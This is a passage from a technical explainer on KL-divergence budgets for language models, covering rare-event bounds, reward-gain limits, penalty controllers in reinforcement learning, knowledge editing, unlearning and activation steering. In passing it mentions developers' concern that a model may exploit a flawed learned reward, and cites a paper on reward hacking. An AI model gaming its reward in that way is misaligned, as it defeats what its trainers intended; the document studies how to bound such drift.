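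GPT-5 mini's 15 reversals all started from such unanimous answers, so a sentence or two of added context probably moved each of those decisions by at least 0.66 nats. A KL limit in training compares two models on the same prompt, so it doesn't limit how much one model's answers differ between prompts. Park offers the budget as a diagnostic rather than an account of how companies train their models, which seems right. Park also concludes that models which never reversed are structurally unable to give certain recommendations, but three short framings can't establish that.

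### Rare events

Pinsker's inequality gives a loose bound for rare events. With a budget of 0.02 nats, it allows an event's probability to rise from 0.1% to as much as 10.1%. Solving $\mathrm{kl}(p\|0.001)=0.02$ for $p$ gives a much lower limit, about 1.2%. The bounds differ because Pinsker's inequality replaces the curvature of the KL divergence, $1/[p(1-p)]$, with its minimum of 4, and the curvature is far larger when $p$ is small. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives a refined version of the inequality that partly accounts for this. For a budget, it is better to solve the exact equation, which a computer can do almost instantly.

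The table gives the highest probability that an event can reach, with the changed model first:

| Original probability | 0.02 nats | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.29% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 22% | 53% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 8% | 36% | 77% |
| 10% | 16% | 26% | 69% | 100% |

These percentages are low, but they can be large increases over the original rate. Raising an event's probability from one in a million to 1% takes about 0.082 nats. In a service that answers a million requests a day, the event would go from about one case a day to 10,000. Whether 0.082 nats is a small budget depends on how harmful the event is, since a leaked password matters far more than an odd turn of phrase.

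With the original model first, the same change takes 0.010 nats. The figure would be almost the same from a starting probability of one in a trillion, because nearly all of the divergence comes from the 1% of probability that other outputs lose. With the changed model first, raising the event from one in a trillion to 1% would take 0.22 nats. Under an original-first budget of $\delta$ nats, even a behaviour that the original model practically never showed can reach a probability of about $1-e^{-\delta}$, which is 2% for 0.02 nats and 95% for 3 nats.

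Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove a limit that needs no equation-solving:

$$p\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)+\ln 2}{\ln(1/q)}$$

For a budget of 3 nats and an event with probability one in a million, the bound gives 27%, close to the exact 26%. It is loose for small budgets, because the ln 2 in the numerator is larger than the budget. The bound also holds when all three quantities are averages over many prompts. Suppose an intervention makes a one-in-a-million behaviour certain on 1% of prompts and changes nothing elsewhere. Each affected prompt has a divergence of 13.8 nats, so the average is 0.138 nats. Producing the behaviour 1% of the time on every prompt would take only the 0.082 nats calculated above.

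### The largest gain in a score

A developer may also want to know how much improvement a budget permits. Let $r$ be a score for each response, such as a reward or a rating for politeness. The distribution with the highest average score within the budget is an exponential tilt of the original:

$$\pi_\lambda(y)=\frac{\rho(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z}$$

This is the formula from the discussion of KL penalties, with $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$ and the rescaling written out as $Z$. To see why nothing does better, take any distribution $\pi$ and write out its divergence from the tilt. Rearranging gives

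$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)+\ln Z$$

Within a budget of $\delta$, the first divergence on the right is at most $\delta$ and the subtracted one is at least zero, so the average score is at most $(\delta+\ln Z)/\lambda$. The tilt reaches this bound if $\lambda$ is set so that the tilt uses the whole budget.

For a weak tilt, the average score rises by about $\lambda\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score under the original model. The divergence is about $\tfrac12\lambda^2\sigma^2$, as Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *See Only When Needed*, show for a method that tilts a vision-language model's attention towards the relevant parts of an image. Eliminating $\lambda$ gives a square-root law:

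$$\text{largest gain}\approx\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$$

A budget of 0.02 nats permits a gain in average score of about a fifth of a standard deviation, and doubling the gain takes four times the budget. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula is exact at any size, so 0.5 nats permits a gain of one standard deviation and 2 nats permits two. With 2 nats, the changed model's average response could score higher than about 97.7% of the original model's responses.

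For other distributions, the formula based on the standard deviation can underestimate the gain. In the dinner example, with a score of 1 for "great" and 0 for "good", the standard deviation is 0.4 and the formula gives a gain of 0.095, but the true gain is 0.1. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a strict limit by replacing the standard deviation with the sub-Gaussian constant, which is at least as large and also reflects how common extreme scores are. Here that constant is about 0.465, and the limit is 0.110. For any score between 0 and 1, the constant is at most one half, and using one half in the square-root law gives Pinsker's inequality. Scores with heavier tails can gain more from the same budget.

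Mroueh stresses that a better training algorithm can't beat the limit, because the limit depends only on how the original model's scores are distributed. A simple method called best-of-$n$ sampling comes close to it by drawing $n$ responses from the original model and keeping the one with the highest score. Mroueh proves, under mild assumptions, that best-of-$n$ diverges from the original model by at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or 1.84 nats for the best of 16. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, while the most any method could achieve with 1.84 nats is 1.92.

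The square-root law also limits changes in scores that training doesn't target. Under a weak tilt towards $r$, any other score moves by the product of $\sqrt{2\delta}$, its own standard deviation, and its correlation with $r$ under the original model. If longer answers tend to be more polite, with a correlation of 0.3, a tilt towards politeness that uses 0.02 nats lengthens answers by about 0.06 standard deviations. Real training doesn't produce a perfect tilt, so length can change by more than this. A budget of 0.02 nats permits a change of 0.2 standard deviations in length, even if length is uncorrelated with politeness.

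### Where the limits apply

All of these limits assume that the budget holds on the same inputs used to judge the behaviour. In Mroueh's formulation, the budget is an average over a stated distribution of prompts, so the limits apply to averages over that distribution and give no guarantee for prompts outside it.

An average budget of $\delta$ gives a weaker guarantee for a subset of the prompts. The mean divergence on any fraction $w$ of them is at most $\delta/w$, because divergence is never negative. A budget of 0.02 nats therefore allows a mean of up to 0.2 nats on a tenth of the prompts, where an event's probability could change by up to 32 percentage points. On a hundredth of them, it allows up to 2 nats and a change of up to 93 points.

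The budget also has to cover the whole output that someone judges. A limit of 0.02 nats per token keeps each next-token probability within 10 points of the original model's, given the text so far, but over 500 tokens it adds up to 10 nats, which allows almost any change to the response. A limit of 0.02 nats per response adds up to 2 nats over a hundred independent responses. The distribution of each response stays close to the original model's, but the chance of at least one bad event in the hundred could be very different.

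A developer can also calculate the budget from the event they want to limit. Suppose the event's original probability is 0.1%, and the developer wants to keep it under 1% on any group containing a tenth of the prompts. Going from 0.1% to 1% requires 0.014 nats, so the average over all prompts has to stay below a tenth of that, or about 0.0014 nats per response. The 6-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used for vivid description is more than 4,000 times as large.

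## Keeping training and weight edits within a budget

A developer sets a KL budget in nats, but training and editing change a model's weights, and two weight changes of the same size can have very different effects on its probabilities. For small changes, the Fisher information converts one into the other. This is a matrix $F$ that records how strongly each weight, alone and together with every other weight, affects the model's log-probabilities. If $\Delta\theta$ is the list of changes to the weights, then

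$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

In the dinner example, if the log-odds of "great" are the model's only weight, the Fisher information is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The log-odds rise by 0.54, so the formula gives 0.023 nats, while the true KL divergence is 0.028 nats.

For a model with billions of weights, $F$ is far too large to write down, so developers measure the divergence and adjust the training instead. But they can still use the formula to estimate how much to shrink the weight changes in a finished model that is over its limit. Divergence grows with the square of the change, so multiplying every weight change by $\sqrt{3/4}$, or about 0.87, should reduce a divergence of 4 nats to roughly 3. The developer then has to measure again, because the approximation gets worse as changes get larger. Shrinking the changes will also lose some of the intended effect.

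### Adjusting the penalty weight

Ziegler and colleagues put the KL penalty into the reward. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, training maximises

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Averaged over the changed model's responses, the subtracted term is $\beta$ times the sequence-level KL. They also rescaled the learned reward to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the original model's text. With a $\beta$ of 0.3, each extra nat of KL therefore has to raise the reward by at least 0.3 standard deviations to offset the penalty.

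The rescaling matters because only the ratio of penalty weight to reward scale affects the result. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows this by dividing the objective by the reward scale. With normally distributed rewards and a standard deviation of 1, the best possible model under a penalty weight of $\beta$ diverges from the original model by $1/(2\beta^2)$ nats. A target of 6 nats therefore needs a $\beta$ of about 0.29. If $\beta$ is 10% too low, the divergence rises to 7.4 nats. Real rewards aren't exactly normal and training doesn't find the best possible model, so the calculated $\beta$ is only a starting value.

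To hit a target, Ziegler and colleagues used a controller, a rule that changes $\beta$ after each measurement:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

Suppose the target is 6 nats, $\beta$ is 0.3 and the latest batch of responses has a divergence of 9 nats. The relative error is 0.5, which the clipping reduces to 0.2. Multiplying by 0.1 gives an increase of 2%, so the new $\beta$ is 0.306. At 6.6 nats the error would be 0.1 and $\beta$ would rise by 1%, to 0.303.

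The clipping stops one noisy measurement from disrupting training, but it also makes the controller slow. Doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 updates. Training starts with zero divergence, so the controller lowers $\beta$ by 2% per update. If the divergence takes 100 updates to come near the target, $\beta$ will have dropped to 13% of its starting value. That may be far too weak to keep the divergence near the target, and the divergence can overshoot while $\beta$ climbs back. A developer who uses this controller should measure the final model's divergence rather than assume it ended on target.

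### Dual updates

The same kind of rule follows from the constrained problem itself. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains vision-language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to reason at length on hard problems and briefly on easy ones. It treats the KL budget as a limit on how far the model may depart from the original to do this. It uses the Lagrange multiplier form given earlier, the expected reward minus $\kappa\,(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)-\delta)$, where $\kappa$ is the penalty weight and $\delta$ is the budget.

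For any fixed $\kappa$, let $D(\kappa)$ be the highest value that any model can reach on this objective. A model within the budget has a bracket of zero or less, so it scores at least its own reward. $D(\kappa)$ is therefore at least the best reward available within the budget. The lowest value of $D$ gives the tightest upper bound on that reward, and finding it is called the dual problem. If the model can represent any distribution, this bound equals the best reward within the budget.

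The slope of $D$ at $\kappa$ is $\delta$ minus the divergence of the best model for that $\kappa$. If this model is over the budget, the slope is negative, so raising $\kappa$ brings $D$ down. If it is under the budget, $\kappa$ should fall. Chen and colleagues use the update

$$\kappa\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\left(\kappa\left(1+\alpha\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\delta}-1\right)\right),\,\kappa_{\min},\,\kappa_{\max}\right)$$

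In the dinner example, suppose the budget is 0.028 nats and $\kappa$ starts at 1. The best model then outputs "great" 40% of the time and diverges by 0.109 nats, almost four times the budget. With $\alpha=0.1$, the first update raises $\kappa$ to 1.29. If training converges again before each update, the second raises it to 1.45, and further updates bring it closer to 1.86, the weight that matches this budget.

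Ziegler and colleagues' rule is nearly the same, but they clip the error, while Chen and colleagues clip the weight itself. If a run is at ten times its target and both rules use a gain of 0.1, Ziegler's rule raises the weight by 2% and Chen's raises it by 90%. Chen's rule therefore reacts faster but is more sensitive to noise. It also can't enforce the budget once $\kappa$ reaches its maximum.

Chen and colleagues argue that these updates converge to the budget, but their argument doesn't guarantee convergence in their training runs, because a real network can't represent every distribution. Their training algorithm also differs from the theory in two ways that matter when relying on the budget.

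The theory limits the sum of the token-level divergences over a response, but the training loss divides this sum by the response's length. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 22,619 tokens on a hard mathematics competition and 279 on primary-school problems. At the same divergence per token, an answer to a competition problem could have 81 times the total divergence of an answer to a primary-school problem.

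The algorithm also relaxes the penalty in stretches where the model is unusually uncertain about the next token, and excludes those stretches from the divergence it compares with the target. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, the target is 0.01 nats per token, and 50 tokens in uncertain stretches diverge by 0.5 nats each. If the other tokens average 0.01 nats, the controller would count about 10 nats and treat the response as on target, although the excluded tokens bring the total to about 35.

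The relaxed penalty may still be a good way to train. Chen and colleagues sort problems by how many of eight attempts succeed and give each difficulty level its own KL target. Adding this scheme and the relaxed penalty to GRPO raised average accuracy on four visual benchmarks from 53.4% to 54.7%. The gain is modest, and accuracy doesn't measure how closely the run kept to its KL targets.

### Which recipes still use the penalty

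Reasoning models have made the penalty less standard than it was in 2019. Their rewards often come from programs that check answers, so developers worry less about a model exploiting a flawed learned reward. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, drops the penalty. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) says that supporters of this choice expect models to diverge naturally as they learn to reason step by step. *DeepTool* (2026), a method for training models to reason while using tools, also sets the penalty weight to zero. It still clips each update as PPO does, which limits how far the model moves from its latest version but not how far it drifts from the original.

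*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with a zero penalty, the objective depends only on expected reward, so training is free to erase abilities that earn no reward. Even on one prompt, models with the same score can then differ greatly in their divergence from the original. Suppose that the original model answers correctly 25% of the time. The always-correct model with the least divergence removes the wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones. Its KL divergence, with the changed model as the first argument, is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A model that always gives one particular correct response, which the original wrote one time in a million, is 13.8 nats away.

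DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. It also corrects the gradient of the $k_3$ estimator by weighting each sample by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. The gradient then accounts for changes in how often each token appears, as well as changes in the log-ratio. In the dinner example, this would change the gradient from 0.100 to the correct 0.113.

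Researchers still disagree about where to put the penalty. Shah and colleagues got their best results by subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward. Chen and colleagues put the penalty in the loss instead, arguing that subtracting it from the reward adds noise to the comparison between responses. They calculate that this noise grows with the square of the penalty weight when divergence and reward are uncorrelated. The calculation is sound, but it covers only noise, not bias, so Shah and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about which arrangement trains well.

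NVIDIA kept a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.0001 when it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. Its researchers think the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to models that haven't had any supervised training. Their model could already reason coherently, and they found that the penalty kept training stable and the output varied. But as training went on, the KL term began to dominate the loss and learning slowed. Whenever test scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the frozen reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained.

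*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the reference copy at fixed intervals instead. The method rewards shorter reasoning, and a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason. Replacing the copy keeps the change gradual within each interval while allowing the total change to grow.

NVIDIA's model improved by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles, but NVIDIA also changed the clipping, sampling and training data, so these gains are weak evidence about the effect of the KL penalty. The published reasons for keeping or dropping the penalty are mostly based on what each team found to work for training better models. A developer who has promised a limited footprint has a different reason to keep it.

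### Drift across stages

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the comparison model is usually the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Divergence measured from a checkpoint leaves out everything that changed before that checkpoint.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a useful rule for how resets add up. If training converges in every round, the best model in round $i$ is the same as the best model with the original comparison and a penalty weight of $\beta/i$. The reason is that each round multiplies the previous probabilities by the same factor:

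$$\pi_i(y)\propto\pi_{i-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\propto\rho(y)\,e^{i\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Five rounds on the dinner example, with $\beta\approx1.86$ throughout, give the following:

| Round | Probability of "great" | KL from the start of the round | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.034 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.036 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.033 | 0.55 |
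| 5 | 0.79 | 0.027 | 0.80 |

No round adds more than 0.036 nats, and the five rounds sum to 0.16, but the final model is 0.80 nats from the original. For small changes in the same direction, the divergence from the original grows with the square of the number of rounds, because KL behaves like a squared distance. Adding up the divergences of separate stages can therefore badly understate the divergence between the original and final models.

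The same paper compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference model and lowered the penalty weight to $\beta/i$ in round $i$. The two methods have the same ideal end point, but in practice the schedule did worse than resets, though better than a fixed weight. The paper's explanation is that a reset, unlike the schedule, keeps the model near the good region it found in the previous round.

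There are decent reasons to change the reference model during training. A developer who does so should also keep a copy of the original model and measure the total KL divergence from it after each stage.

### Preserving other predictions during an edit

A knowledge edit changes a model's weights to replace a stored fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. The edit has to make the new answer likely, so the useful limit is on how much the model's other outputs change.

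KLOD, the editing method by Jeong and colleagues, treats different token positions differently. Suppose that an edit consists of a three-token prompt and a two-token answer. The predictions of the prompt's second and third tokens count as prompt positions, and the predictions of the two answer tokens count as target positions. This gives three measures, all with the original model first:

- **Prompt KL** compares the full next-token distributions at prompt positions.
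- **Target KL** compares the full distributions at target positions, so it includes the intended change.
- **Non-target KL** is the answer-excluded KL described earlier, with only the correct answer token left out at each target position.

The training loss combines a push towards the new answer with penalties on the non-target and prompt divergences:

$$L=L_{\text{odds}}+0.6\,L_{\text{non-target}}+1.2\,L_{\text{prompt}}$$

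For each answer token with probability $p$, the push is

$$\max\left(0,\;\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

At a probability of 1%, this term is 6.33. It falls as the answer becomes more likely and reaches zero at 85%, after which it stops raising the answer's probability. Cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, continues to raise it towards 100%. Cross-entropy also doesn't distinguish between raising the new answer's probability and redistributing probability among the alternatives.

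Jeong and colleagues changed a single weight matrix in each model. The table compares KLOD with LocFT-BF, which trains the same matrix with ordinary cross-entropy, after 3,000 counterfactual edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Result | Before editing | LocFT-BF | KLOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer on the edited prompts | 0.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| New answer on paraphrases | 1.2% | 55.8% | 47.4% |
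| Top prediction unchanged on unrelated prompts | 100% | 1.9% | 44.8% |
| Average score on five general benchmarks | 62.1 | 41.9 | 60.8 |

KLOD left far more predictions on unrelated prompts unchanged than LocFT-BF did, and the advantage held across three random seeds. It still changed more than half of them, a large side effect for a method designed to avoid side effects. Its edits also carried over to paraphrases less often than LocFT-BF's. Raising the 85% threshold to almost 100% increased the paraphrase score to 62.4% but cut the share of unchanged predictions to 19.5%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, KLOD beat LocFT-BF on both paraphrases (68.1% against 55.2%) and unchanged predictions (29.5% against 8.1%).

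The KL terms account for most of the benefit. Removing both reduced the share of unchanged predictions on Llama to 2.0%. Removing only the non-target term reduced it to 9.2%, and removing only the prompt term reduced it to 41.3%. Leaving the answer out of the comparison also helped. Without the prompt term, penalising the full target KL instead of the non-target KL reduced the share from 41.3% to 32.9%, because the full penalty works against the edit.

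By the chain rule, the target KL equals the divergence of the choice between the new answer and everything else, plus the non-target KL times the original probability of everything else. On the edited prompts, the non-target KL was only 0.15 nats, so raising the answers accounted for about 4.8 of the 4.94 nats of target KL. Moving an answer from almost zero to the 85% threshold takes only 1.9 nats. An average of 4.8 corresponds to a final probability of about 99%, so many answers evidently went well past the threshold. Nothing in the loss lowers them again, because the term that raises an answer stops acting past the threshold and the non-target term ignores the answer's own probability.

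Jeong and colleagues call the edits sequential, but KLOD trains on all of them together, in shuffled batches over 25 passes, so the results don't show how it would handle facts that arrive one after another over months. On a set of question-and-answer edits, the share of predictions that KLOD left unchanged also fell from over 85% at 3,000 edits to around 60% at 150,000, compared with roughly 30% for LocFT-BF.

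Methods that apply edits cumulatively can fail abruptly. AlphaEdit includes a KL term in each update, with a weight of 0.0625. Qwen gave the new answer on 88% of edited prompts after 1,000 counterfactual edits and on none after 3,000. Llama gave it on 80% after 3,000, so the failure depends on the model as well as the number of edits. Including a KL term in every update therefore doesn't guarantee a usable model after thousands of edits.

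Some safeguards for edits don't use KL as the limit. AlphaEdit uses a null-space constraint, which restricts each update to weight changes that leave a layer's output the same for a stored sample of inputs. This can protect the sample but still miss nearby facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, AlphaEdit turned 71% of the neighbouring facts meant to be preserved from right to wrong.

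Huang and colleagues check an edit before changing the weights. Their program computes the internal representations that the edit should produce, tests whether these lead to the intended answers, and abandons the edit if too many fail. A developer with a KL budget could similarly apply an edit to a copy of the model, measure the divergence, and discard the copy if it is over the limit. Unlike a penalty, this check can rule out a model that exceeds the budget.

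### Retained data in machine unlearning

Machine unlearning trains a finished model to lose something, such as a copyrighted passage or instructions for making a weapon. A common loss combines a term that makes the unwanted text less likely with a KL term on separate data whose predictions should stay the same:

$$L=L_{\text{forget}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{retained}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

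The two sets of data need separate treatment because successful forgetting requires a large divergence on the data to be forgotten. If the original model gives a completion a probability of 90% and unlearning cuts this to 1%, the divergence is at least 3.8 nats, taking the original model as the first argument. A single budget averaged over both sets would either prevent the forgetting or allow heavy damage to the retained data.

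Ordinary training on the retained text is an alternative, but it pushes the model towards the exact words in that text and can teach it something new, while the KL term preserves the original model's probabilities for all possible next words, including its uncertainty. The KL term requires an extra pass through the original model, or storage for its predictions.

The KL term protects only what the retained data represents. If a developer removes instructions for a dangerous chemical reaction and keeps only encyclopedia articles and casual conversation in the retained set, the loss does not directly limit damage to the model's knowledge of harmless chemistry. The retained set should therefore include material close to what the model has to forget, and the developer should set aside a separate sample of such material for testing.

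### Prompts outside the training set

Controllers and KL terms hold down the divergence on the prompts used in training. Jeong and colleagues' measurements on Llama show how much higher it can be elsewhere. KLOD's penalties applied only to the edited prompts, but they also measured paraphrases and unrelated prompts:

| Divergence after 3,000 edits (nats per token) | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Unrelated prompts |
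|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt KL | 0.031 | 0.150 | 0.135 |
| Non-target KL | 0.147 | 0.579 | Not measured |
| Target KL | 4.94 | 1.76 | 1.13 |

On prompts outside the training set, the penalised divergences were about four to five times as high. Prompt KL would have been within a limit of 0.05 nats on the edited prompts but far above it on the others. Target KL has a different meaning in the last column, because all of it is a side effect on unrelated prompts, whereas most of it on edited prompts is the change the developer asked for.

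KLOD's non-target KL also had a long tail. Across edited prompts and paraphrases together, its mean was 0.36 nats per example, but one example in a hundred exceeded 3.1 nats. KLOD still did much better than LocFT-BF, whose median was 8.4 nats.

A developer can use the training measurements to adjust a run, but needs a separate set of prompts to decide whether the model passes. If the model fails and the developer trains it further, the next check needs new prompts. Each set should include ordinary requests, requests close to the intended change, and any rare requests where a mistake would be especially harmful.

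## Keeping activation steering within a budget

A developer usually sets the strength of activation steering by multiplying the steering vector by a number. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that researchers know this number matters but have little theory about how to choose it. Methods also differ in how they set strength. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares methods that take a multiplier, an angle of rotation, or a target for how closely the activations line up with the vector. To tell whether a multiplier of 2 is stronger than a rotation of 30 degrees, a developer has to look at what each does to the output.

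Vectors of equal length can change a model's output by very different amounts, so length is a poor common limit for steering methods. A vector that raises every logit equally changes no probabilities, while another of the same length might change which word is most likely. KL divergence measures the change in the output distribution directly, and for small vectors a simple formula estimates it in nats from the vector.

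### Half the variance of the logit changes

Let $d_i$ be the amount that steering adds to the logit of token $i$. Imagine adding it gradually, so that a fraction $s$ of the change is in place and $s$ runs from 0 to 1. With $A$ again standing for the logarithm of the summed exponentials, the divergence from the original at that point is

$$s\,\mathbb{E}_s[d]-A(z+sd)+A(z)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average under the partly changed distribution. As $s$ grows, $A(z+sd)$ rises at the rate $\mathbb{E}_s[d]$, and $\mathbb{E}_s[d]$ rises at a rate equal to the variance of $d$. Two terms cancel, which leaves a growth rate of $s\,\mathrm{Var}_s(d)$. The total is therefore

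$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\int_0^1 s\,\mathrm{Var}_s(d)\,ds\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_\rho(d)$$

The first part is exact. The approximation assumes that the push is too small to change the variance much, so it uses the variance under the original distribution throughout. If the original model comes first in the KL divergence, the weight inside the integral is $1-s$ instead of $s$. That weight also integrates to one half, so the approximation is the same in either order.

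Suppose that the original model describes a dinner as "good" with probability 0.6, "great" with 0.39 and "awful" with 0.01. Steering raises the logit of "great" by 0.5 and leaves the others alone. The average change is 0.39 × 0.5 = 0.195, the variance is 0.39 × 0.5² − 0.195² = 0.059, and half of that is 0.030 nats. The table compares this with two other logit changes of the same length:

| Logits raised | Half the variance | Exact KL, changed model first |
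|---|---|---|
| "great" by 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| "awful" by 0.5 | 0.0012 | 0.0017 |
| All three by 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

Raising "great" uses about 18 times as much of the budget as raising "awful", because the model was already quite likely to say "great".

If the method adds a vector $u$ just before the last layer, then $d=Wu$ and the approximation becomes $\tfrac12u^\top Fu$. This is the Fisher formula from the discussion of weight changes, with the steering vector in place of the weights. But most steering acts on earlier layers. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to them with the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that describes how the final hidden state responds to small changes at the earlier layer. Adding a vector $v$ there produces a divergence of about $\tfrac12v^\top(J^\top FJ)v$.

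Wang and colleagues calculated this matrix exactly for the smallest GPT-2 model, whose activations have 768 dimensions. A vector in the most sensitive direction produced roughly 50 to 95 million times as much KL as one of the same length in the least sensitive direction, a difference that a limit on length would not account for. Nearly all of the KL came from the equivalent of 18 to 131 directions, depending on the layer. In two models with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 dimensions, it came from the equivalent of three to six, although the researchers had to use an approximation that kept only 50 directions.

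The same matrix can help choose a direction. Among the vectors that change a concept by a set amount, the team picked the one with the lowest estimated KL. They tested this on changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs", and measured the divergence among all the other words. For the same amount of change, five existing methods had median divergences 1.4 to 6.5 times as high as this one on GPT-2, and 1.8 to 3.6 times as high at the early and middle layers of the larger models.

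Some of that advantage comes from other parts of the method. When the team replaced only the KL measure with plain length, the divergence was 1.3 times as high on GPT-2 and 1.8 and 2.5 times as high on the larger models. At the deepest layers they tested in those larger models, where the KL measure was more even across directions, the difference was not significant. The tests cover only the next word and three simple points of grammar, so they provide little evidence about steering for something like honesty over a whole response.

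### Setting the strength from a KL limit

Reasoning models often write far more working than a problem needs. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, steered them towards shorter working and used a KL limit to set the steering strength. For each of 50 problems, they took the model's own long working and a concise version written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They recorded the activations at the end of each version and averaged the differences to get a vector, which they then added at one layer for every token the model wrote. They limited the KL divergence to 0.001 nats per token, with the original model as the first argument.

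The formula needs two numbers. The first, $a$, is how far the logits move per unit of push when the push is tiny. The second, $L$, limits how quickly the Jacobian can change as the push grows, and assuming that such a limit exists is the main assumption of the method. At strength $\gamma$, the logits then move by a total length of at most $\gamma a+\tfrac12L\gamma^2$. The variance of the logit changes is never more than half their squared length, so

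$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)\le\tfrac14\left(\gamma a+\tfrac12L\gamma^2\right)^2$$

To find the strength for a limit of $\varepsilon$, Azizi and colleagues expand the square, drop the $\gamma^4$ term and solve the cubic equation that remains. They then multiply the answer by $1-L\gamma/4a$ to make up for the dropped term. If $a=1$, $L=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the cubic gives 0.051 and the correction lowers it to 0.045. A developer can skip the cubic, though. Taking the square root of both sides leaves a quadratic equation, and its solution uses the whole limit:

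$$\gamma=\frac{\sqrt{a^2+4L\sqrt{\varepsilon}}-a}{L}$$

This gives 0.0505 in the example. Ignoring curvature altogether would give $2\sqrt\varepsilon/a$, or 0.063, which is too strong to guarantee the limit.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than in the algebra, because the team estimated both numbers from 50 sampled activations. They used the median for $a$, so about half of the samples had a higher value. Where $a$ is three times the median, the divergence could be about nine times the limit. But the bound is also very loose. It counts the change in every logit in full, including those of the many thousands of tokens with almost no probability. The true divergence may therefore be well under 0.001 nats, but it has to be measured to know.

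The steering shortened the working on two sets of mathematics problems without a noticeable loss of accuracy:

| Model | Problems | Accuracy before and after | Average tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7 billion parameters | MATH500 | 88.8%, 89.0% | 3,984, 1,543 |
| | GSM8K | 88.6%, 88.6% | 1,080, 536 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama, 8 billion | MATH500 | 89.2%, 89.2% | 3,554, 2,353 |
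| | GSM8K | 89.1%, 89.3% | 2,610, 850 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | MATH500 | 93.8%, 94.2% | 4,508, 2,222 |
| | GSM8K | 96.5%, 96.4% | 1,530, 830 |

A limit of 0.001 nats per token is enough to remove 61% of a response because the total budget grows with the number of tokens. With the original model first in the KL divergence, the total covers the original model's text, and 3,984 tokens at the limit come to about 4 nats. A budget of that size allows almost any change to a response.

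The team also tried a range of strengths on the 7-billion-parameter model and found that accuracy began to fall close to the strength they had calculated from their formula. This is encouraging, but they tested only one model on one set of problems, and the formula doesn't take accuracy into account. A limit of 0.01 nats would have given a strength up to about three times as high, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either limit.

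A follow-up paper, *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026), examines which parts of a steering vector cause the damage. For three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it measures how sharply the loss on a target word curves as the vector changes in each direction. The main part of this curvature is again the matrix $J^\top FJ$. The loss curved 50 to 3,727 times as sharply in the sharpest direction as in the flattest one estimated, and only 1% to 5% of a typical vector's squared length lay along the 15 sharpest directions.

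Removing that small part barely changed the vector's length or direction, but it lowered the upper bound on its curvature by a median factor of four. The cleaned vectors also gave better results in generated text in all 25 conditions tested. Used alone, the sharp part moved 53% to 100% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the condition. The paper describes this as a reversal in every condition, which overstates the low end, since 53% is close to chance.

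When a steering vector exceeds the KL limit, this suggests removing the directions that add the most KL instead of shrinking the whole vector. Suppose 3% of a vector's squared length lies in directions that add 100 times as much KL per unit of squared length as the rest. Those directions then account for about three quarters of the divergence. Removing them reduces KL about as much as halving the vector would, but keeps nearly all of the vector's length.

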